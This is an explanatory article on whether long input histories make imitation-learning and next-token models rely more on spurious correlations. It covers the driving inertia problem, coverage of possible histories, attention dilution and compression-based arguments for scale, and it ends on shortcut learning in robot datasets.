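# Spurious correlations in models that learn from long input histories

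## What the disagreement is about

A spurious correlation is a relation between an input and the right answer that holds in a model's training data but fails where people use the model. Models that predict the next word of a text or a robot's next movement can take in a short or very long record of what came before. Researchers disagree about whether a long record makes spurious correlations a worse problem. Some think it does, because a longer record contains more information that can mislead the model. Others think that training on enough varied data teaches a model to ignore misleading information, even in a long record.

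A driving experiment shows how such a correlation arises. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to drive a car in a simulated town. They used imitation learning, recording an expert driver (an automated one with full knowledge of the traffic around it) and training the network to reproduce the expert's actions. This produced a policy, which is a model that chooses actions from observations. At each moment, the policy received a single camera image, a navigation command such as "take the next right", and the car's speed. The speed was included because a still image does not show whether the car needs to speed up or slow down.

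In the recordings of expert driving, a car stopped at a red light stays still in every frame until it pulls away, so the rule "if the speed is near zero, do not accelerate" predicts the expert's action correctly almost all the time. It is a bad rule for driving, because once the policy has stopped the car, the low speed reading makes the policy likely to keep it stopped regardless of the traffic light. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They blamed it for any failed run in which the car stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before the time limit. Such runs became more common as they trained on more hours of driving.

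History, or context, means everything the model receives as input from earlier time steps or earlier text. The speed reading works as a very short history because a car's current speed depends on what it has just been doing. The expert stood still because of the red light, and low speed was an incidental feature, or false cue, that predicted this action without being the reason for it. Researchers in imitation learning call reliance on such a feature causal confusion. The fault appeared in rollouts, which are runs where the model's own actions affect the input it receives next. Rollouts lead to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, because a policy that makes even small errors soon reaches situations that the expert never recorded.

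Language models learn in a similar way. In next-token prediction, a model trains to predict each piece of a sequence from all the pieces before it. These pieces, or tokens, can be fragments of words, patches of an image or movements of a robot arm. If the sequence is a recording of an expert at work, predicting the expert's next action is imitation learning. Developers usually start with pretraining, a large training run on broad data, and then adapt the model to particular tasks. A model's context window is the most history it can take in at once.

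Models cannot avoid the problem by ignoring history, because some tasks depend on it. A driver at a stop sign has to know who arrived first, and a robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee cannot see the first one after it has dissolved. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BPP*, a paper on robot memory, that the best-performing robot policies typically act on the current observation alone, which limits them to tasks where the past does not matter.

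### Three kinds of false cue

False cues differ in where they come from, and that decides what would get rid of them.

Some spurious correlations are chance coincidences in a finite sample. For example, a red van may happen to be by the road in most of the clips where the driver brakes. A feature as random as a coin toss matches ten recorded yes-or-no decisions about once in a thousand tries, and thirty decisions about once in a billion, so these coincidences gradually disappear as new recordings are added. They do the most harm when there are many candidate features and few recordings.

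Other features correlate with the correct answer throughout the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a company records all its driving in a city that paints the kerb yellow at busy crossings. Yellow paint will predict braking, and the correlation won't be due to chance, so another thousand hours of recordings from the same city would only confirm it. Recordings from cities that paint their kerbs differently would break it.

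Another source of spurious correlations is traces of the model's own past outputs. The history records the expert's actions during training but the model's own actions in use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose camera image includes the dashboard can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. A common case is the copycat problem, in which the policy repeats the previous action instead of responding to the present situation. The cue can fail even when the town, weather and traffic match the recordings, because the model has replaced the expert as the driver. More expert recordings do not obviously help, but recordings of the model's own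 mistakes, with an expert's corrections, might.

The categories overlap. In the inertia problem, for example, stopped cars stay stopped in the recordings, and in a rollout the policy's own braking causes the low speed.

### Long inputs cause other troubles too

A model can fail on a long input by overlooking a relevant item, without relying on any false cue. For example, a driving policy may act as though a car that reached the stop sign first, twenty seconds earlier, had never appeared. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish this fault from reliance on a false cue, but in principle an experimenter can do so by editing the input. Changing a false cue that the model relies on changes its answer, while changing an item it overlooked does not.

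Computing limits are a separate reason to shorten the history, and doing so for that reason doesn't show whether longer histories teach a model false cues. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne Villasevil, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists computing demands and spurious correlations as distinct obstacles. Longer histories need more memory during training, and the resulting policies often perform worse. Robots also have to act in time. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that has to work within a few hundred milliseconds. Feeding past camera images one by one into the main model becomes too slow after a few time steps.

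### The long-history argument

The long-history argument is that longer histories make models rely more on false cues. Each added second of history brings more features into the input, and some of them will correlate with the expert's actions without causing them. Training rewards only correct prediction, so it does not favor a cause over a feature that always occurs with it. When the policy is in use, the correlation no longer holds and the policy makes an error. That error becomes part of the history, which then resembles the recordings even less, and this leads to further errors.

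Torne Villasevil and colleagues write of "a growing set of input features", some of them spurious, and warn that policies relying on the spurious ones can predict very well on familiar data but generalise poorly in deployment. Sobol Mark and colleagues emphasise coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible histories the training data contain. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so human operators can record only a small fraction of them, and mostly record near-expert performances. A robot that fumbles the sugar spoon three times has a history unlike any in the recordings, even though the coffee is in an ordinary state. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) makes the same point about cars, that coverage becomes sparser as a model observes more variables, including the car's own speed and earlier commands.

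Researchers who train robots by imitation largely accept that spurious correlations explain why history is hard to use. Sobol Mark and colleagues call this "conventional wisdom", and de Haan and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that access to more information can make an imitator worse. The view has softened somewhat since. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that a policy with a plain, unfiltered history did not fail as badly as earlier work had reported, though it still performed well below a policy with access to the true state of the task. They still want robots to have memory, and propose giving the policy a few well-chosen past frames instead of the whole record.

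### The scale argument

The scale argument is that large and varied next-token training makes models rely less on false cues, even with long histories. A false cue that improves predictions in one part of a large data set causes errors in another. Yellow kerbs, for example, don't help prediction in most cities. A model that has to predict well across all cities does better, on average, by relying on patterns that hold everywhere, and the causes of an action tend to hold more widely than things that merely accompany it.

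Physical Intelligence holds a version of this view for robots, though it warns on its web page that badly designed memory can aggravate spurious correlations. Its MEM system, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text), performed as well as a memoryless version on tasks that need no memory. Torne and colleagues attribute much of this to pretraining data that mixed episodes of varying quality, speed and control frequency with internet video. They say only that such diversity "can prevent spurious correlations" that may arise from smaller, more uniform robot data. The mixture also contained the robot's own attempts and human corrections, which bear directly on traces of the model's own outputs, so breadth is not the only possible explanation. Chelsea Finn co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 paper by Torne Villasevil and colleagues. The two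 positions are compatible, since a researcher can hold the first about small data sets and the second about large ones.

Tesla's account concerns a much longer input. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, told a computer-vision workshop in October 2025 that a single network drives its cars, using camera video, the route, the speed and other readings. In that talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said thirty seconds of this input comes to about two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to about two: the next steering command and the next acceleration. A post he published the same week, reproduced in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), gives the arithmetic. Seven cameras recording 36 frames a second, at five million pixels a frame, produce about 1.5 billion tokens in thirty seconds if each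 token is a patch of five pixels by five. Maps, motion readings and sound add more, and the two billion total is plainly a round figure. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk at another workshop in June 2026, Elluswamy (2026) called the calculation an illustration and not the exact configuration.

Elluswamy describes the same danger as the long-history argument. In a February 2026 talk of the same title, he said that "the network can learn all kinds of spurious correlations", and in June he gave the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. His main remedy is data from Tesla's fleet, which by his figures can generate 500 years of driving every day. The company keeps only a selection, which it finds using automatic triggers, small networks that look for particular scenes, and mismatches between the model's predictions and what happened. He also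 said that training the network to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions helps it learn the right correlations.

This is a company's description of its own product. Elluswamy supports it with collision statistics and footage of single incidents, such as a car that slows down before the skidding vehicle ahead hits the barrier. The footage suggests that the network responded to something relevant, but it cannot show how the same network would have driven with five seconds of history or a tenth of the data, which are the comparisons that matter to the dispute.

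### Where the predictions differ

If the long-history argument is right, rollouts should get worse when researchers lengthen the history without changing the data, at least once the history is longer than the task requires. If the scale argument is right, the same decline could occur in a policy trained from scratch on a hundred demonstrations, but not in a model with broad pretraining. A decline in a small experiment therefore doesn't favor either argument. In tasks that require memory, a longer history also supplies missing information, which can hide any harm from false cues.

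Both sides expect chance coincidences to fade as the data grow and the history length stays fixed, but they disagree about how fast. Anyone who blames coverage should expect slow progress with long histories, because each extra step multiplies the number of histories to cover. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, varied length and data together and report that simply lengthening the history is less brittle than the literature had suggested, with the losses concentrated where data are scarce. The inertia problem, by contrast, grew with the hours of driving. A defender of the scale argument can reply that those hours all came from one simulated town and one automated driver, and Codevilla and colleagues themselves warn that the diversity of driving data may not grow as fast as its volume. That reply is fair, but it makes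 the scale argument depend on variety rather than volume, and variety is much harder to measure than hours.

A sharper test deliberately reverses a cue. The experimenter starts the car from a standstill in front of a green light, or switches the dashboard light on at random, and observes whether the policy follows the cue or the cause. If the long-history argument is right, models trained on longer histories should make more errors on this test; if the scale argument is right, models with broader pretraining should make fewer, whatever the length of the history. This test comes closest to measuring reliance on a false cue directly, but someone has to think of the cue beforehand, and two billion tokens can contain many cues that nobody has thought of.

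The disagreement also depends on how researchers measure performance. They can score a model's predictions on held-out recordings, which are kept out of training, or they can score rollouts, in which the model itself acts. Held-out recordings expose chance coincidences, which do not recur, but not a regularity that runs through the whole data set or a trace of the expert's last action, because both predict as well there as in training. If the long-history argument is right, adding history can therefore improve the held-out score and worsen the driving, a pattern that de Haan and colleagues found in earlier driving research. Under the scale argument, the two measures should improve together once the data are broad enough. A language model's error on held-out text is also measured on recorded data, so a steady fall in that error as the context gets longer does not refute the long-history argument.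 Elluswamy accepts that a model trained on large amounts of driving data can predict recorded driving very accurately and still not drive well, and he ranks evaluation as the hardest of the three problems he describes.

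## Why a longer history offers more false cues

The more features a model can choose from, the more useful the best of the irrelevant ones will look by chance. Statisticians have worked out the size of this effect, so chance is the easiest part of the argument about long histories to check.

### Chance matches

Suppose a researcher has n independent recordings, each with one number to predict, such as how hard the driver braked at the end. The recordings also contain p features that have nothing to do with braking. Across all possible recordings, each of these features has a correlation of zero with the braking. In a finite sample each has a small correlation by luck, typically around 1/√n, and a learner that searches for good predictors will find the largest. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, call this the maximum spurious correlation and derive its distribution.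 For a single feature, it is roughly

r ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm comes from the shape of the bell curve. Each chance correlation, multiplied by √n, behaves like a random draw from a bell curve, and the tails of that curve are so thin that even a great many extra draws barely raise the largest one.

Take a driving policy that receives 20 unrelated features at each time step.

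| Length of history | Features (p) | Largest chance correlation, 200 recordings | Largest chance correlation, 20,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 20 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 100 steps | 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 steps | 200,000 | 0.35 | 0.035 |

A correlation of 0.35 is large enough for a useless feature to account for about an eighth of the variation in braking. (The formula runs slightly high. With the correction that Fan and colleagues include, typical values for 200 recordings are about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.33.)

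The formula depends on the logarithm of the history length and the square root of the number of recordings. Making the history 10,000 times longer only doubles the largest chance correlation, while collecting 100 times as many recordings divides it by ten. To bring the 10,000-step policy back down to 0.17, the researcher would need about 815 recordings instead of 200. If chance were the only problem, researchers could offset a long history with relatively little extra data.

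Models combine features, though, and combinations fit noise much better than single features do. Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics, with gene activity measured in 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and after refitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. By the formula above, the best of 47,292 unrelated measurements would reach a correlation of about 0.49 by chance in a sample of 90, and a combination of 25 would have a much higher one. Fan and colleagues therefore compare such a fit with the best that 25 unrelated features could achieve, instead of with zero.

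The simple formula assumes that the features are unrelated to each other, that extreme values are rare, and that the recordings are independent. Video breaks the first assumption, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, but this matters little. If only a tenth of the 200,000 features were distinct, the figure would drop from 0.35 to 0.31. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 features, half of them strongly correlated with each other, and saw only a modest effect.

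Whether the recordings are independent matters much more. The lighting, the tablecloth and the human operator's habits usually stay the same throughout a demonstration, so for features like these, n is the number of demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, the largest chance correlation for 200,000 features is still 0.35. The robot that Sobol Mark and colleagues used records 50 time steps a second, and their longest tasks take up to 90 seconds, so 200 demonstrations of that length would contain 900,000 time steps. Treating each time step as independent would wrongly reduce the estimate to 0.005, which is negligible.

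Features that drift slowly cause similar trouble. The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 that unrelated time series can have large correlations, which he called nonsense correlations. The standard example is a pair of independent random walks, where each value is the previous value plus a random step. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains that for random walks, in the continuous limit, the spread of possible correlations stays the same however long the walks continue. If the paths instead keep returning to an average value, the correlation fades with time, at a rate that depends on how quickly the influence of past values dies out. Filming at a higher frame rate doesn't change that rate. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that even distance correlation, a measure that also detects curved relationships,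 stays above zero for independent random walks of any length. A battery running down or a bowl slowly filling up can behave like a drifting path, so a researcher who wants to rule out such matches needs more separate runs rather than longer ones.

### Learners that can ignore most of their input

A chance correlation does harm only if the learner uses it, and whether it does depends on the learning method. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) showed this for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The paper compared two kinds of regularisation, or penalties on large weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set most weights to exactly zero. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which makes them small but seldom zero.

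Ng proved that with L1 regularisation, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. In experiments with 100 training examples and a single relevant feature, the error stayed low with L1 regularisation even when there were 1,000 features, but with L2 regularisation it rapidly approached chance level (50%) as the number of features grew.

In the same paper, Ng calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating all the inputs, in training and in use, leaves its predictions unchanged. Such a method cannot favour rules that use a single feature over rules that use a blend of all of them. Ng proved that every rotationally invariant method does badly on some very easy problem, where the answer depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. The number of examples the method needs for that problem grows at least in proportion to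 the number of features. Logistic regression with L2 regularisation is rotationally invariant, and so are ordinary neural networks that start from symmetric random weights.

Going from 100 steps of history to 10,000 multiplies the number of features by 100, but multiplies its logarithm by only about 1.6. A network that receives the whole history as one long list of numbers could therefore need 100 times as many recordings, in the worst case, to learn a rule that depends on a single number in the list. Ng's bound does not show what happens in transformers, the networks behind most language models and many recent robot policies, because a transformer applies the same weights to each token separately before combining them, so blending different time steps would change its predictions.

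### Histories missing from the recordings

Unlike chance matches, false cues that come from poor coverage can persist as recordings are added. Copying the previous action is one example. Sobol Mark and colleagues point out that a policy can also learn other irrelevant temporal patterns from a long series of observations, even if the input contains no past actions.

As histories get longer, a fixed set of demonstrations covers a smaller share of the possible ones. Consider a robot that moves items from a bin into a box with sides so high that its camera cannot see how many are inside. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so there are 1,024 possible records after ten attempts and 1,048,576 after twenty. Two hundred demonstrations can include at most 200 of the possible records at either length.

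That count exaggerates the difficulty, since most of the million records are very unlikely. The difficulty depends on whether the records that are common in use are also common in training. Suppose the human operator succeeds in 95% of attempts and the trained policy in 80%, and that attempts don't affect each other. Four or more failures in twenty attempts will then occur in 1.6% of the operator's runs, or about three demonstrations out of 200, but in 59% of the policy's rollouts. There are 4,845 ways to arrange exactly four failures among twenty attempts, and the policy has about three demonstrations to learn from.

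A policy whose only input is the result of its latest attempt doesn't have this problem. The 200 demonstrations contain 4,000 attempts, about 200 of which are failures, so both possible inputs, success and failure, appear many times in the training data. However, that input doesn't show how full the box is.

A policy with the full record can work out how many items are in the box, but it can more easily learn to close the lid after a certain number of attempts or a certain time. Elapsed time is a false cue that only a policy with a history can use. In the demonstrations, the number of attempts nearly matches the number of items in the box, with an average difference of one item after twenty attempts. In its own rollouts, the policy fails more often, so after twenty attempts this rule overestimates the contents by four items on average, and the policy closes the lid too soon.

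More demonstrations help here only because the operator sometimes fails. Counting attempts and counting items give different answers only in the 200 failures in the data, and those failures push training towards the right rule. If the operator never failed, the two counts would match in every demonstration, and adding more demonstrations would not help training distinguish them.

Reinforcement learning theorists have studied a closely related problem, off-policy evaluation, which is estimating how well one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The error depends on how much more often the new policy reaches a situation than the old one did. If each situation is defined as an entire history, these ratios multiply from step to step. In the example, a failure is four times as likely in a rollout as in a demonstration, so a run of twenty failures is 4²⁰ (about a trillion)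 times as likely, though it would almost never happen in either.

Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, show that this exponential growth is avoidable under some conditions. One condition concerns beliefs, meaning what an observer should conclude about the hidden state of the world after seeing a history. Many histories lead to the same belief. If all that matters is how many items are in the box, the 1,048,576 records of twenty attempts reduce to 21 possible counts, from zero to twenty. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) also uses the distance between beliefs, so that data about one history helps with estimates for others that lead to similar beliefs. This also removes the exponential growth if the problem is smooth enough.

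This is the best theoretical reply to the coverage argument, because it shows that the exponential count applies to the raw histories and not necessarily to the task. It is less helpful for training a robot. Neither paper is about imitation learning, and a network that receives raw histories still has to learn which of them are equivalent from the same 200 demonstrations, in which counting attempts works almost as well as counting items. A researcher therefore cannot use the exponential count to determine how many demonstrations are enough. On one real robot task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that a policy with a plain history eventually caught up with their keyframe method as they added demonstrations.

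### Attention spreads over more tokens

A longer history can also make it harder for a transformer to use the right information, even if that information is present and the model has learned to look for it. For each prediction, a part of the transformer called an attention head scores every token, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The conversion, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens. The head then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' contents.

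Suppose one relevant token has a score m points higher than all the others, which are tied. Among T tokens, its weight is

e^m / (e^m + T − 1)

With a margin of 5, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only 0.015 among 10,000. The 9,999 irrelevant tokens each get a tiny weight, but together they get more than 98% of the total. A margin of about 9.6 would restore the relevant token's weight to 0.60. The increase of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100, the factor by which the input grew.

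In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on every token must shrink in proportion to 1/T as the input length T grows. They also proved that such limits exist for any trained transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary continuous layers, so every head that attends to the whole input must eventually give each token very little weight.

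Dilution might become severe only at lengths nobody will ever use, depending on how large the margins are in real models. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured each head's margin, the gap between its highest and lowest scores. The average was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a margin of 5.7, a head could put no more than about 3% of its weight on any single token among 10,000. Some heads had much wider margins, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. A head with a margin of 14.8 could still put over 99% of its weight on one token among 10,000. Dilution at practical lengths therefore affects some heads far more than others.

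A small model with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of at most 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Because the larger sets were far longer than any in training, this doesn't show that a model trained on 16,384 items would fail, since training on long inputs would reward larger margins.

Adaptive temperature is one of several corrections that make attention sharper. It increases the differences between scores when a head's attention is too spread out. When Veličković and colleagues tried it on the task of finding the largest item, accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. They describe it as an ad hoc fix that their theorem still applies to.

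A more direct correction is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) uses the factor s ln T, where T is the input length and the model learns the number s. With s = 0.43, the paper's illustrative value, a margin of 5 gives the relevant token a weight above 0.99 among either 100 or 10,000 tokens. In the paper's experiments, small language models trained with this change on sequences of 1,024 tokens could retrieve a key fact fairly reliably from inputs up to about ten times as long.

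Theorists are still working out how strong the correction should be. Chen, Lin and colleagues (*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, 2025) analyse a simplified transformer and find that the factor should grow as ln T. If it grows more slowly, attention blurs all the tokens together, and if the multiple of ln T is too large, each token attends only to itself. Hayase and Karakida (*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, 2026) show that the right factor depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest. When all the competitors trail by the same fixed margin, as in the example above, ln T is correct. When they ran a real language model, Qwen-7B-Chat, on inputs longer than those it was trained on, it predicted best with a factor that grew roughly as the square of ln T or slightly faster.

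Dilution makes a model overlook relevant information, which is a different fault from relying on a false cue. Sharper attention would help with dilution, but a model that attends to the wrong token would then rely on it even more. Veličković and colleagues warn of a similar effect, in which forcing a head to attend only to its top-scoring item can reduce accuracy because the wrong item sometimes scores highest on long inputs.

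Dilution could still encourage false cues indirectly. Averaging over 10,000 tokens almost erases a fact that appears in one of them, but it preserves anything that appears in all of them, such as the tint of the lighting. If the tint predicts the answer in training, a head that spreads its attention evenly can easily use it. This is plausible, but these papers measure how sharply models attend and how accurate they are, not which cues they rely on.

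### The cost of finding a rule that uses few tokens

The main theoretical defense of transformers is that attention suits rules that depend on only a few tokens. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a task like looking for a small lesion in a medical scan. Each input is a sequence of noisy tokens, and in positive cases a faint pattern is added to a few of them at random positions. A classifier that averages all the tokens needs the pattern's strength to grow with the square root of the sequence length. A classifier with a single attention layer needs it to grow only with the logarithm of the length, provided its weights are well chosen. When the input grows from 100 tokens to 10,000, the averaging classifier needs a pattern ten times as strong, while the attention classifier needs one about twice as strong.

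Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* that finding such a rule can take surprisingly little data, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They counted the meaningfully different functions a transformer can represent when its weights stay below a fixed size. The fewer there are, the fewer examples it takes to rule out the wrong ones. Attention weights always add up to one, so small changes to the scores alter a head's output by an amount that depends on the largest change to any score, not on the sum of the changes. Extra tokens therefore add little to the range of possible functions, and so to the number of examples needed.

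Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on strings of random bits. The correct answer was 1 only if three particular bits were all 1, and the model had to discover which three. A string of 400 bits contains about 10.6 million possible trios. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, so no method can reliably identify the right trio from fewer than 24 examples. For a string of 10,000 bits, this minimum rises only to 38. In their example runs with 400 bits, a transformer overfitted with 100 training examples and found the correct rule with 200. Across different lengths, the number of examples required grew more slowly than the length of the string.

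The proof assumes that the model's weights stay bounded, but picking out one token from a long history requires large score margins. In Edelman and colleagues' constructions, some weights have to grow with the logarithm of the length, as the margin does in the softmax example. If the model also learns a separate code for each position in the input, the amount of data needed could grow in proportion to the length instead of its logarithm. The theorem also addresses how much data is enough in principle, not whether training will find the rule. For some rules, such as whether the number of 1s among a few hidden bits is odd or even, finding the rule becomes much harder as the input gets longer. Edelman and colleagues' transformers did learn rules of this kind with three hidden bits, but in strings of only 10 to 20 bits.

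The result is useful only if real tasks depend on few tokens. For text, there is some evidence that they do. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model saw only its recent context and a small selection of distant tokens. Those few distant tokens were enough to recover nearly all the improvement in prediction that the full context provides. Robot tasks can be similar, since a robot searching drawers needs to remember only which ones it has already opened.

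Still, a rule that uses few tokens can be false. Edelman and colleagues' theorem, like Ng's, assumes that the model will meet the same kinds of input in use as in training. Under that assumption, a cue that works in training also works in use unless it matched by chance, so these results address only chance matches. In the example of the robot and the box, "close the lid after a certain time" is a simpler rule than "count the successful attempts" because it needs only a clock. A learner that finds simple rules easily will find that one easily too, and if the operator never fails, nothing in the demonstrations will contradict it.

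## Why training on large-scale prediction might remove false cues, and where that argument stops

A much larger and more varied set of demonstrations would probably contradict the rule of closing the lid after a fixed time. Some operators would be clumsy and some boxes would be bigger, so a model that relied on elapsed time would predict those recordings badly. The scale argument depends on errors like these. Its strongest version combines a theorem about the best possible prediction with a less certain claim about which patterns training finds.

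### Why extra history should not hurt prediction

Language models and many robot policies learn by minimising log loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is 0.15 bits when that probability is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. A model that makes confident predictions from a false cue therefore incurs a large loss whenever the cue fails in the training data.

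The lowest average loss that any model can reach is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which measures how uncertain the answer Y remains for someone who knows the input X. More input cannot increase it:

H(Y | longer history) ≤ H(Y | shorter history)

The proof is short, because a model with the longer history could ignore the extra part and predict exactly as before. The two sides are equal only if the extra history adds no information about the answer. If a model predicts its training distribution worse with more history, training has not found the best predictor, perhaps for lack of data or computing power. Scale should help with both.

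Extra history can also reveal a cause that the current frame doesn't show. Suppose drivers in one city brake for a pedestrian at the kerb 90% of the time, and drivers in another city 25% of the time. If a model sees a single frame with no sign of which city it shows, it can only predict an average weighted by the amount of data from each city. With equal amounts, that average is 57.5%, which is wrong for both cities. More recordings don't fix this, and changing the mixture only changes the average. Ten minutes of preceding local traffic would show the model how drivers in that city behave.

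In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a training method. They train a next-token predictor on sequences of inputs from the same environment, such as one city, so the earlier inputs can reveal which environment it is. As the sequence grows, the lowest achievable loss approaches H(Y | X, E), the loss of a model that knows the environment E. Under a further assumption about how inputs, answers and environments are related, every added input lowers the loss. This is the best theoretical argument for long histories, but it assumes the history eventually reveals everything relevant about the environment.

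The guarantee is much narrower for environments not seen in training. Gupta and colleagues consider simplified data in which the features for each answer follow a bell curve. They prove that a suitable learner can predict as well as possible in a new environment if that environment is more like some training environment than like any training environment with the two answers swapped. A city where yellow paint marks the quiet crossings instead of the busy ones could easily fail that condition.

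### The compression argument

The inequality describes the best predictor but doesn't show that training will find it. Some supporters of scaling fill this gap with an argument about compression. A model that predicts well can also encode its data in fewer bits, since a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A shallow pattern such as "yellow kerb, so brake" compresses a varied collection poorly, because it needs a separate exception for every city where it fails. As models grow and compress better, fewer patterns remain good enough to keep, and the true causes should always be among them. The training text for language models also includes a great deal about causes, in textbooks, repair manuals and arguments about whether one thing led to another.

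A model can learn the cause and still keep the false cue. Any feature that improves prediction lowers log loss, so a model that has learned why drivers brake will still use yellow paint in the city where yellow paint improves its predictions. If the cause is missing from the input, as with the local driving custom, a model may infer a hidden cause, but fixed recordings often don't contain enough information to determine which inference is right.

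### An example with two sources of data

Suppose half of the training data comes from source A and half from source B. The model has to predict a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the driver brakes, and the two answers are equally common. A true signal, such as a pedestrian stepping out, is right 90% of the time in both sources. A false cue, such as yellow paint, is right 95% of the time in A but only 50% in B, which is no better than chance. Assume that, for a given answer, the errors of the signal and the cue are independent.

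The best predictor then weighs each feature by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the feature is right. Over the pooled data the cue is right 72.5% of the time, which gives it a weight of 0.97, compared with 2.20 for the signal. Because the data is varied, the predictor follows the signal whenever the two disagree, as expected under the scale argument.

If the model can recognise the source, perhaps from the road signs or the camera's colours, it can use different weights for each one. The cue gets a weight of zero in B but 2.94 in A, which is larger than the signal's 2.20. In A, the model will therefore predict from the paint even when the paint and the pedestrian disagree.

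The table shows the result of using each model in a new place that looks like A except that the paint is random.

| What the model uses | Training loss (bits) | Training accuracy | Loss in the new place (bits) | Accuracy in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.47 | 90% | 0.47 | 90% |
| Signal and cue | 0.41 | 90% | 0.53 | 90% |
| Signal, cue and source | 0.32 | 92.5% | 1.14 | 50% |

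Each extra input lowers the training loss, as the inequality guarantees, but raises the loss in the new place. Ignoring the inputs and giving each answer a probability of one half would produce a loss of 1 bit per prediction, so the model with the lowest training loss does worse in the new place than random guessing. The inequality still holds because it compares averages over the training distribution, which does not include the new place.

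Training on varied data removes a false cue only where the model cannot use the data's source as a cue. This condition is harder to meet with longer histories, because thirty seconds of lane markings, shop signs and traffic will usually show which city the car is in, while a single frame may not.

A long history could also help the model avoid this error. The signal and the cue agree 86% of the time in A but only 50% in B. Over twenty past situations, that is about 17 agreements in A and 10 in B. A model that used this agreement rate to identify the source would detect in the new place that the paint no longer matched the pedestrians, and its accuracy would return to 90%. But in training, appearance identifies the source perfectly from the first frame, so learning this safer method would not reduce log loss.

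Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show how the amount of data enters. They treat learning as a search for the rule p with the lowest total cost,

L(p) + N × (average loss of p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and N is the number of training examples. A complicated rule has a high fixed cost, and it becomes worthwhile only when it saves enough bits over enough examples.

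In the two-source example, a rule that uses only the cue loses 0.85 bits per prediction. Suppose that weighing the cue against the signal takes 1,000 more bits to describe, and that recognising the source takes another 10,000. (These description lengths are invented.) Counting both the rule's description and its prediction losses, the cue-only rule takes the fewest bits in total up to about 2,300 examples. From there to about 107,000 examples, the rule that takes the fewest bits follows the signal whenever the signal and cue conflict. Beyond that, the rule that recognises the source takes the fewest, and the model again relies on the cue in source A.

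More data can thus remove a false cue and later bring it back in a more elaborate form. Marty and colleagues call the range of data amounts in between a robustness window. It starts sooner when the training environments are more diverse and lasts longer when the sources are hard to recognise. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, adding a colour that partly predicted the answer and small watermarks that a network could exploit only by memorising many patterns. The networks' choice of features changed in the same way as the ideal compressor's. A longer history would presumably end the window sooner by making the source easier to recognise, but experiments on single images cannot confirm this.

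### Robot datasets that barely overlap

Robot data closely resembles the two-source example. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separately collected datasets. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went to pick up a coke can. The spoon task came from one dataset and the can task from another, and Xing and colleagues think the policies relied on the scene's appearance and neglected the instruction.

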